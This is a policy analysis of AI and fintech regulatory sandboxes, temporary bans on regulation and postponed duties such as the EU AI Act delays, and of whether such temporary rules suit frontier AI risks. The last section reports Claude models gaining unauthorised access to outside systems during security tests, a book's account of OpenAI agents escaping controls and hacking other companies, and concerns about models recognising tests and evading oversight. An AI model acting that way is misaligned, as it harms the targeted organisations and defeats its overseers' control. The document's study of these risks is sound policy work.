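Two studies of the UK's financial sandbox cover the same five groups of firms, which the Financial Conduct Authority admitted between 2016 and 2019, but their findings differ on whether taking part helped. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered. They had usable investment data for 56 of the 118 firms. They compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later, and 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never took part but were similar in age, industry and location. Both comparisons gave almost the same result.

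Firms' chance of raising money in a given quarter also rose by 3.1 percentage points. The average chance was 6.1%, which is where the often-quoted 50% increase comes from. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. It was strongest for small, young firms and weaker where the chief executive already had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission reassures investors who cannot easily judge a new firm, and that the regulator's advice reduces legal costs and uncertainty.

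The 15% figure is hard to interpret, because a firm that raised money 50% more often, in deals of the same size, would raise 50% more money. The mismatch probably arises because the estimate is based on the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, and firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters. With so many zeros, the estimate mixes how often firms raise money with how much they raise, and it would change if the amounts were in dollars instead of millions of dollars. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

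Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that start-ups did not do significantly better after entering the sandbox than before. The researchers paired each sandbox start-up with another from the same industry and founding year, taken from a database of high-growth companies. The sandbox firms were larger, averaging 22 employees compared with 11, and raised money in 17% of quarters compared with 13%. Hellmann and colleagues infer that the sandbox mainly attracts or selects stronger firms.

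| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Compared with | Later entrants, and 158 matched firms | 38 matched high-growth start-ups |
| Change in the chance of raising money in a quarter | Up 3.1 points | Down 1.4 points, not significant |
| Main conclusion | Taking part helps firms raise money | Stronger firms take part |

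Selection is a serious problem for any such study because the authority looks for firms with a new and useful product, and those firms might have done well without the sandbox. Comparing earlier with later entrants removes much of this problem, since the authority chose all of them, but it does not account for timing. The authority also requires firms to be ready to test, and a firm about to launch a product is likely to be looking for investors. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in funding before entry, which is reassuring, but the same pattern would appear if firms entered the sandbox and approached investors in the same month.

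Hellmann and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a benefit either. Their published figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, which includes Cornelli and colleagues' estimate. They again found no gain in another comparison, limited to firms that entered at different times. They suggest that the two teams' different statistical controls explain part of the disagreement. On this evidence, the sandbox probably selects stronger firms and may also help them raise money sooner.

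The evidence on survival is thinner. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), the published version of Cornelli and colleagues' study, also found that entering the sandbox improved firms' chances of survival and led to more patents. EMARKETER's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* reports that 22% of 108 participants had gone out of business, including nine of the 24 in the second group. Many start-ups fail, so without a comparison group this figure cannot show whether the sandbox helped. Some failures may even be a good result, if a test showed that a product did not work before thousands of people had bought it.

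Sandboxes may also help firms that never enter them. Hellmann and colleagues found that when a firm joined the UK sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. This suggests that investors weren't just moving money from one firm to another. But the results were significant for only some of the intervals tested, and the authority may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

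### What happened to users

Neither study measured complaints, financial losses or compensation. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability. They later added survival and patents, which are also outcomes for firms.

Funding is a poor substitute for these measures, because a product can attract investors and still treat its customers badly. If investors treat admission to a sandbox as a sign of quality, it may reassure customers too, even though the regulator has approved only a test. Ahern cites scholars who call this "risk-washing". The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports the related criticism that sandboxes make an industry look well regulated without dealing with risks to the financial system.

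Few complaints would be weak evidence that an AI system is safe, because small tests miss rare harms and people often cannot tell that a system has harmed them. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, let alone that it ranked theirs unfairly. Somebody therefore has to look for errors instead of waiting for complaints.

Accounts from participants usually describe what the firm gained. The Global City, a website that promotes London's financial sector, reports that the bank Shawbrook used the Financial Conduct Authority's test facilities to try out large language models for fighting financial crime. The bank gained access to several leading models and a secure place to test them. To judge the effect on customers, we would also need to know how many people the models wrongly flagged as suspicious and how long it took to correct the mistakes.

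### What regulators learned

The best evidence of learning would be a rule that a regulator changed, kept or dropped because of a test. Clear cases are hard to find. Hellmann and colleagues describe a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the UK regulator on a way for investors to certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same method. This shows how one firm's arrangement can spread, but Hellmann and colleagues do not trace it to a sandbox test.

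Utah's AI office came closer to the goal. Its study of mental health chatbots helped shape a law, although a government can study a product without exempting anyone from a rule.

Spain's AI sandbox has produced the most substantial public output of any so far. The government accepted applications until 30 January 2025 and opened the tests on 3 April. According to Ahern, it chose 12 high-risk systems from 44 applications, and innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score. The systems included tools to assess borrowers, screen job applicants, recognise faces, transcribe emergency calls and warn of incidents in crowds. The national data protection agency and the agency for medicines and medical devices also took part.

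Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation held the sandbox's closing event on 12 June 2026. The ministry (2026) described the aim as producing practical guides to help companies, especially small ones, adapt to the EU's AI Act. Spain's AI supervisory agency had already published guides in December 2025. The ministry called them the result of the sandbox in *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). They are meant to be a reference until the technical standards for high-risk systems are ready.

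Any company can read the guides, which explain how to follow the rules, so the benefits reach well beyond the 12 participants. Spain's sandbox could show whether firms were able to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it was not designed to find out whether people would be worse off without those duties. The duties had not begun to apply, so there was no exemption from them to test.

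The guides also appeared six months before the sandbox closed, so the first versions could not include its final results. The introductory guide from AESIA, the supervisory agency, uses hypothetical examples of high-risk systems, which are useful to companies new to the law. Regulators elsewhere would learn more from details of the real cases, such as which systems failed a test, how much the repairs cost and which requirements made no difference.

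### How many EU countries have an AI sandbox

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), an April briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reported that only Spain had a working AI sandbox as of August 2025. The count comes from Ahern, who searched public sources in June 2025, so it was about ten months old when the briefing appeared.

| Position in mid-2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
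| Sandbox running | Spain |
| Carrying out plans | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Intention declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Missing from the count | Greece |

Marcelin wrote that the 16 countries in the largest group had not communicated their plans. Ahern wrote only that they had not announced detailed plans and might have been preparing some. The group includes Denmark and France, whose data protection authorities had already run sandboxes on AI and privacy law. The count covers only sandboxes built for the AI Act, so it leaves out relevant experience that some countries already had.

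Later figures add little. The Regulatory Review still gave the total as one in May 2026, but without a new list of countries. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) repeated the Parliament's figures in July and also named Luxembourg among the countries running a programme. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has piloted a simulated sandbox and joined a European pilot project. More countries may have opened sandboxes since then, but they are under less pressure to because the EU has moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027.

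### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern groups the obstacles under these three headings. Capacity is the most basic, because a sandbox needs staff who understand AI, product safety and fundamental rights, and who have time to supervise each test closely. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, write that national authorities have limited technical expertise in assessing AI, and in some countries none. They base this on their own work with companies, not on a survey, and are developing a tool to help.

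Authorities cannot buy one standard test for all AI systems, because each use needs its own measures and pass marks. An object detector that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for a security camera that alerts a guard, but not for a driverless car that has to detect pedestrians. Choosing the measures and interpreting the results takes expertise, and an authority without it would have to rely on the firm it is supervising.

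Experience with financial sandboxes may help, though the evidence is weak. Eight of the ten countries in Ahern's first three groups had run a financial sandbox, compared with eight or ten of the 16 countries without detailed plans, depending on which of Ahern's two lists is correct.

Coordination is difficult even within one country. A recruitment tool can raise questions for the data protection, equality and consumer authorities, and each keeps its own powers during the test. When several countries run sandboxes, firms may choose the most lenient one. Advice from a sandbox could also conflict with the technical standards that European bodies are still writing. Some variety between countries would be useful if they recorded their results in the same way, because regulators could then compare approaches.

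The EU has begun to address this. The European Commission published draft common rules for AI sandboxes in December 2025, and the AI Office may now run a sandbox at EU level. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on principles for sandboxes in all fields (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles cover cooperation, scrutiny and the assessment of effects, and they allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

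Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The principles are not binding, so they will simplify regulation only if national authorities publish what they learn and lawmakers use it. Frequent changes would also make the rules less stable. *Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that the AI Act's openness to continual experiment already has this effect.

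The last obstacle is that firms may not want to take part. Participants remain bound by the law and liable for damage, and they may have to reveal trade secrets or weaknesses to an authority that also deals with their competitors. Their exit report does not certify that the product complies. Once the technical standards are ready, if a firm follows them, its system will be legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A large company with good lawyers may therefore prefer to follow the standards without joining a sandbox.

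Spain received 44 applications for 12 places, so some firms see a benefit, at least while no standards exist. Small firms probably have the most to gain from free advice, but they have the fewest staff to handle an application and months of supervision. Ahern suggests requiring participants to buy insurance that would compensate anyone harmed in a test. That would protect the public better than reducing firms' liability, though a small firm might need help paying the premium.

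### Signs that a sandbox is producing evidence

The number of participants shows how busy a sandbox is, but a programme that only granted exemptions could report the same number. The table lists better measures.

| Subject | Useful evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The rulemaker keeps, changes or drops a rule for all firms and cites the test results | Number of waivers or participants |
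| Failures | Reports explain which tests the authority stopped, and why | Success stories |
| Users | Errors, complaints and losses per 1,000 users, compared with a similar product outside the sandbox | No complaints received |
| Firms | Progress compared with applicants that narrowly missed a place | Money raised by participants |
| Wider use | Other firms and regulators rely on the results | Number of guides published |

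Comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it would largely solve the selection problem in the UK studies. Spain could do this because it already scored its applicants. Spain's twelve places are too few for a reliable result, but 27 programmes of that size would admit 324 systems. If the programmes used similar scoring and followed both groups for two or three years, researchers could learn much more than they have from the UK's financial firms.

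Authorities also need to record tests in a form that others can use. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note that informal trials give results that are hard to compare or reuse. With Finnish partners, they built a technical test environment that keeps approval decisions and activity logs as part of the evidence. A regulatory sandbox could publish similar records of each test, with trade secrets removed.

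A regulator's decision to keep or tighten a rule after a test would be especially good evidence. If a regulator tests dozens of rules in a sandbox and finds them all unnecessary, it is probably choosing cases to justify exemptions.

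## Temporary bans on regulating and postponed start dates

A sandbox lifts a rule for a few firms, but a legislature can also keep a whole industry free of a rule for a fixed time, either by banning states or regulators from making one or by postponing an enacted rule's start date. Supporters usually argue that the industry is young and that lawmakers will know more later, much as Gersen argues for temporary laws. But legislatures can renew a ban by default too, and the people the rule would have protected then remain unprotected. Two American bans have lasted long enough to be useful precedents for AI.

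### The ban on internet access taxes

In October 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred states and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. Thirteen states that already taxed access could continue to do so. The extensions in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), and their exact enactment dates come from the annotated statute in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023).

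| Became law | Ban then due to end | What the extension was based on |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1998 | 1 October 2001 | Original ban, with a commission to study online commerce |
| 28 November 2001 | 1 November 2003 | No other change to the law |
| 3 December 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Dispute over new kinds of connection; Congress ordered a study |
| 31 October 2007 | 1 November 2014 | The study's results and months of hearings |
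| 2014 | 11 December 2014 | Added to a stopgap spending law |
| 16 December 2014 | 1 October 2015 | Added to a spending law |
| 2015 | 11 December 2015 | Added to a stopgap spending law |
| December 2015 | 22 December 2015 | An 11-day extension |
| December 2015 | 1 October 2016 | Added to a spending law |
| 24 February 2016 | No end date | Added to a trade law |

The Congressional Research Service records changes to the ban's terms in only two of the eight temporary extensions. Before 2004, some states had taxed broadband over telephone lines as a telecommunications service rather than internet access. Congress brought these connections under the ban but excluded internet phone calls. It also asked its audit office how the ban affected state revenue and the spread of broadband. The auditors reported in 2006, and Congress then spent months debating whether to extend the ban, make it permanent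 or let it end, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). This was the closest Congress came to the informed second decision that Gersen hopes for, and it extended the ban for seven years one day before the deadline.

The ban lapsed for eight weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003. A state that introduced a tax during a lapse took a risk, because Congress could restore the ban at any time. When Congress restored it in 2004, it let some states keep taxing broadband until November 2005, but only those that had taxed it before the lapse began.

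By 2016 the internet was no longer a young industry, and the evidence that the ban on taxing internet access still helped people get online was weak. The Congressional Research Service thought lower prices probably brought in some new users, but only about 6% of people who stayed offline gave cost as the reason. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, had estimated that states and cities were giving up as much as $6.5 billion a year, assuming all of them would otherwise have charged sales tax on it. The think tank's *Congress Should End* argued for lifting the ban.

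Congress made its temporary ban on state and local internet taxes permanent through a trade bill that won 75 votes in the Senate, according to The Tax Adviser's *Congress Enacts Permanent Ban on State and Local Internet Taxes* (2016). It set the exception for states with older internet taxes to expire on 30 June 2020. Seven states still relied on that exception in 2016 and collected about $563 million a year under it.

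### Safety rules for people aboard spacecraft

A 2004 law gave the US Department of Transportation authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but barred it from proposing most such rules for eight years. Congress wanted to spare the new industry from burdensome regulation while it developed, and the ban became known as a "learning period". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which exercises the department's authority, can still protect people on the ground. It also sets basic training and medical requirements, and requires companies to tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the craft.

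Congress has extended the ban seven times. The March 2024 date comes from the GAO, Congress's audit office, and the other dates come from several Congressional Research Service reports.

| Extending law | Bar then due to end | What the extension was based on |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law, 2012 | 1 October 2015 | Part of a general law on the FAA |
| Commercial space law, 2015 | 1 October 2023 | Came with a schedule of reports on the industry's readiness |
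| Stopgap spending law, 2023 | 1 January 2024 | Short extension |
| Aviation extension law, 2023 | 8 March 2024 | Short extension |
| Aviation extension law, 2024 | 11 May 2024 | Short extension |
| Aviation law, 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Part of a general law on the FAA |
| Defence law, December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Industry groups had asked for more time |

The 2015 law tried to prepare for the end of the bar by requiring the FAA to report every 30 months on the industry's voluntary standards, choose measures of the industry's readiness and commission an independent assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The research organisation RAND published that assessment in April 2023. That September, the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework (quoted in Congressional Research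 Service, 2024). Major industry groups disagreed, saying that companies needed more shared knowledge and should agree on voluntary standards first. Congress then extended the bar five more times, most recently in the annual defence bill, SpaceNews reported.

Waiting for enough flights to show that spacecraft are safe could justify extending the ban for decades. By May 2025 American companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people aboard. One of the 36 suborbital flights, a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, killed a crew member. None of the other 15 missions ended in disaster, but with so few flights the true disaster rate could be as high as about 18% (the 95% upper limit). NASA requires designs for its own crews to keep the estimated risk of losing the crew below 1 in 270. Confirming a risk that low from flights alone would take about 800 flights without a loss.

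The ban may not have caused any deaths so far. It lets the FAA write a rule in response to a death, serious injury or dangerous near miss, but the agency wrote none after the 2014 accident, and the investigators did not recommend one. A stronger criticism is that a learning period may not produce much shared learning. RAND noted that companies may keep accident data to themselves for fear of helping competitors.

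When the ban ends, passengers will not immediately be better protected either. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years from the creation of its advisory committee to publish a final rule. It cannot propose one until January 2028 and must then consult the public, so passengers will probably fly without a rule for some time after that.

Spaceflight is also an unusually favourable case for a ban on regulation, because passengers know they are taking a risk and sign a document saying so. Someone who loses a job offer because of faulty software, or whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack, has not agreed to the risk.

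### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on enforcing most state laws that specifically regulated AI, as part of the budget bill that later made the 2017 tax cuts permanent. Unlike the internet tax ban, which stopped new taxes but spared many old ones, this bar would have suspended existing laws as well. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says it would have replaced the state laws "with essentially nothing".

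The Senate version made some federal broadband funding conditional on states not regulating AI. As opposition grew, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including ones on child safety. Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The vote overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had failed. But the episode suggests that shortening a ban won't save it if people object mainly to what it covers. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

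### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The next major attempt to limit state AI laws would have imposed federal duties on developers in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including theft of a model and attempts by a model to evade oversight, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

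The best argument for one national rule is that a developer usually trains a single model for the whole country. If states make conflicting demands about training, that model has to satisfy all of them, even when it serves customers in other states. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would set American companies back against China, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

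Another argument for the draft's federal half is that states lack the staff and legal powers to supervise frontier developers. Bullock, a legal researcher, makes this argument despite having opposed the draft as written. Illinois requires independent audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors and set minimum requirements. California's law also leaves room for minimal compliance. Bullock cites xAI, whose published safety framework is far less detailed than those of its competitors.

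Critics responded that the draft's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had acted while Congress stalled, and that the draft would prevent them from responding to new harms.

How much protection people would have lost depends on how courts read the word "specifically". Trahan's office listed a few laws the draft would affect, mainly the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and two Californian measures on training data and watermarks. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its stated subject. The Supreme Court once struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. On that reading, the draft would also have overridden Texas's ban on developing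 AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state laws on chatbots for children.

Some of the draft's transparency rules repeated California's law almost word for word, which is evidence that state experiments are valuable. A three-year ban would have stopped states from testing the next set of ideas from 2027 to 2029, when models will probably be much more capable. Bullock also feared that the country could be left with the 2026 rules indefinitely, because Congress so rarely passes AI laws. The eight extensions of the internet tax ban make that worry reasonable, although AI preemption has far more organised opponents.

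The three-year limit on the preemption would still have given critics some leverage. If Congress had deadlocked when the three years ended, states would have regained the power to regulate AI development. Companies that wanted to keep the ban would have had to win another vote, and safety groups could have asked for stronger federal duties in return.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in place of that draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preempt only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. But the preemption had no expiry date, as Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The group also pointed out that the bill would block state laws at once,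 while the new market for independent audits would take years to build. By 4 December a revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws, according to the news site Transformer.

States probably gained more from the narrower scope than they lost from the removal of the expiry date. A broad ban that Congress keeps renewing could block dozens of laws for decades, while a permanent ban on three subjects leaves states free to legislate on the rest. The gap before audits begin is harder to defend, and the sponsors could have closed it by starting preemption on the day the federal duties took effect.

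### The EU's postponed duties

The EU decided to delay its rules for high-risk AI after enacting them. The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the member governments then gave final approval.

| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
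| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one AI sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards and other support were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The AI Act requires a suitable level of accuracy, for example, but a company needs a standard to know how to measure it. Without one, firms would have to guess, and authorities in different countries might reach different answers. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, also cites legal certainty, consistent application across the EU and a more competitive economy as reasons.

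The objection to postponement is that regulators cannot observe a rule's effects until it applies. If the duties had begun in August 2026, regulators would soon have had data on actual compliance costs, the first complaints and perhaps a few enforcement cases. For now they have forecasts, mostly from companies that would prefer fewer duties. The delay may also reward firms that did not prepare and encourage them to wait for another delay next time.

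The objection is strong, but evidence from a rule that nobody knows how to follow would have been poor, because it would have reflected confusion as much as the cost of complying. Spain's sandbox had also shown that authorities can study how firms would comply before the duties begin. The other countries will have little time to do the same. A sandbox that opens on the new deadline will have four months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. That is too short for many tests, but the original dates would have left no time.

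The European Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards were available, with the later dates as a limit. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. These are safer, because a start date that depends on standards gives everyone who dislikes the rule a reason to work slowly on them. Lawmakers can still postpone fixed dates, and late standards would again give them an excuse. The omnibus took nearly eight months to pass, so a second delay to the December 2027 date would probably have to be proposed by about April 2027.

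### What to require of a temporary ban

An end date is harder to postpone if an extension needs its own vote. Five of the eight extensions of the internet tax moratorium passed in spending bills, and the latest extension of the spaceflight moratorium, for three years, passed in a defence bill, so members could not reject them without also rejecting something more urgent. A statute can require a separate vote in each chamber. A later legislature can ignore that requirement, but doing so would at least draw more attention to the extension.

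Data collection needs to be a condition of the ban. A law could protect an AI developer from state rules only while the developer reports serious incidents and the number of people using its models, and submits to independent checks. The law should also state the questions the data will be used to answer, and these should be answerable from the available cases before the ban ends. For example, it is better to ask whether the reports reveal harms that a proposed rule would have prevented than to ask whether the technology is safe.

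Leaving some places outside the ban can also help researchers measure its effects. The 13 states with older internet taxes gave them a group to compare with the rest of the country. A similar exception for existing AI laws would work well for software that ranks job applicants, because employers in one state may have to check for bias while those in another do not. Researchers would learn less about laws on model development. If California requires a safety measure during training, people in every other state use the same safer model, so a comparison between states could show none of the benefit.

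The drafter should also specify what happens when the ban ends. The simplest option is to let existing state laws apply again the next day. The ban should cover enforcement but not enactment, so that states can pass new laws in the meantime that take effect on the same day. If a federal agency is supposed to take over, it should be free to propose and consult on a rule during the ban. Otherwise it risks ending up in the FAA's position in 2028.

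Serious harm may occur before the end date, so the regulator needs an exception like the one for spaceflight. That exception allows the regulator to respond but doesn't require it to. An AI law could require the regulator to publish either an emergency rule or its reasons for not making one within 90 days of a serious incident.

If lawmakers already know roughly which rule they want, postponing its start date is usually better than temporarily banning regulation, because the rule takes effect even if the legislature later deadlocks. A temporary ban makes more sense when nobody can yet write a sensible rule, but only if the law requires someone to collect the evidence for writing one.

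## Whether temporary rules suit frontier AI risks

Even if a law requires someone to collect evidence, legislators may learn little from it about the worst risks of frontier AI. A catastrophe may be unlikely in any one year and irreversible once it happens, so a temporary measure can expire before anyone learns whether the measure was safe.

### Five tests

A temporary measure can let harm through while an exemption is running or after a safeguard lapses. Five questions help a drafter judge that harm in advance:

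1. Would the harm show within the trial? If it takes longer to appear than the measure lasts, legislators will vote on renewal without knowing about it.
2. Could anyone undo it? A company can correct a misleading notice, but nobody can recall a stolen model.
3. Is exposure limited? A cap on users, tasks or places contains the damage if lawmakers guessed wrong.
4. Can a reviewer measure the result? The reviewer needs access, a method that works and permission to publish enough for others to check the conclusion.
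5. Is the fallback law safe? A lapse does less damage if another law still covers the worst cases.

Counting the number of tests passed would be misleading, because one irreversible disaster can outweigh good results on every other test. In the earlier two-period example, losing a needed rule does more damage when the harm is irreversible, exposure is wide or the fallback law is weak.

| Measure | Would harm show in time? | Could anyone undo it? | Is exposure limited? | Can a reviewer measure it? | Is the fallback safe? |
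|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Often not | The duty can return, but missed warnings are lost | No | Partly, by looking for unreported incidents | Weak where no state law applies |
| Safety-framework duties | Often not | Only before a serious failure | No | Compliance yes, effect on risk barely | Mostly voluntary promises |
| Approval before release | Delays would, wrong approvals might not | The developer can withdraw the model but not the damage | Not after full release | Costs yes, prevented harm barely | Only if regulators can still halt a model |
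| Waiver for a frontier developer | Depends on the rule | A model trained under the waiver remains | Only with strict caps | Yes, with access to logs | Yes, if the full rule returns |
| Public release of model weights | Perhaps years later | No | No | Barely, because people run copies privately | No law can recall the copies |

### Incident reports and safety frameworks

Developers can take a long time to find incidents even when they are looking. This weakens the case for letting a duty to report incidents expire, although a legislature can easily restore the duty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models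 to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A six-month trial of incident reporting that began in January would have ended before Anthropic found the January case.

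*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes a similar delay at OpenAI. By their account, AI agents began escaping the company's controls in May and hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares ("So8res") have written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have reason to choose alarming cases. But Anthropic's account of its own delay supports the same conclusion.

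None of Anthropic's four cases seems to have put a life at immediate risk, so the 15-day reporting duty would probably have covered them. The earlier specimen clause lets that duty expire after five years. For frontier developers, it would be safer to keep this wider duty in force by default too. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident doesn't cover incidents nobody has looked for, so the regulator also needs the power to order a search.

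A safety framework is a developer's plan for testing its models and responding if they become dangerous. A reviewer can check whether the developer followed its plan, but a failure may go unnoticed for most of a short trial. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons did not cover those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. The timeline does not show that any contractor sought such help, but a reviewer looking only for visible harm would have missed the fault.

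If a framework duty lapsed, developers could still follow their frameworks voluntarily. In a September letter to the Senate, Brad Carson's advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies object that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. These groups have campaigned for binding standards, but their objection is correct here, because where no state law applied, a company could abandon its framework the day after the duty ended.

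### Approvals, waivers and published weights

A regulator that must approve models before release can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. A wrongly blocked developer will complain at once and can calculate its lost sales, but nobody can point to the disaster that a correct refusal prevented. An evaluation at the end of a trial would therefore record the approval system's costs much better than its benefits, and legislators might let the system lapse for that reason alone.

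Approval at public release may also come too late. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through the company's own internal use. Someone evaluating a law that starts at public release would miss the internal use that comes before it.

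Waivers suit procedural rules better than rules that guard against danger. A developer could test a new format for its safety reports for a year, as long as the regulator still received the same information. A waiver from security testing during training is different because the model remains after the waiver ends, and the developer may also have used the model to build a successor. If a legislature allows such a waiver at all, it should ban using the model to develop others, in addition to imposing the usual sandbox limits.

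The public release of model weights fails the tests most clearly. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, modify it and try to remove its safeguards. Other people's copies still work after the developer deletes the official download, so a one-year permission to publish weights would have a permanent effect.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Independent researchers can study the model, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to the developer. If an equally capable model is already public, one more release may add little risk. A regulator could compromise by requiring a period of hosted use first, when the developer can observe misuse and cut off access. Testers should also try to remove the safeguards during that period, because normal hosted use won't show what people will do once they have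 the weights. The regulator can end the delay later, but it can't reverse publication.

### What legislators learn from a quiet trial

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without an effective safeguard and 0.5% with one. Legislators adopt a safeguard that they think has a 50% chance of working, and five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 97.5% if the safeguard works and 95.1% if it does nothing, so legislators should raise their estimate that it works only from 50% to 50.6%. Neither opponents who call the rule needless nor supporters who say it worked could prove their case from those five years.

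Near misses can provide much better evidence. If an effective safeguard cuts them from eight a year to four, a five-year trial would produce about 20 instead of 40, a difference evaluators could easily detect. But more capable models may cause more near misses even if the safeguard works, and better reporting would also raise the count. Anthropic's risk report lists two further limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. A good record for one generation of models may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

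METR's work shows that measuring AI risk is hard even for specialists. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

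A legislator at a renewal vote could easily misread this finding of low risk as a reason to let a safeguard expire. METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low weakens each time models improve. A second reassuring report would add little if the methods would give the same answer at a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's, which should help reviewers find evidence missing from the company's own reports.

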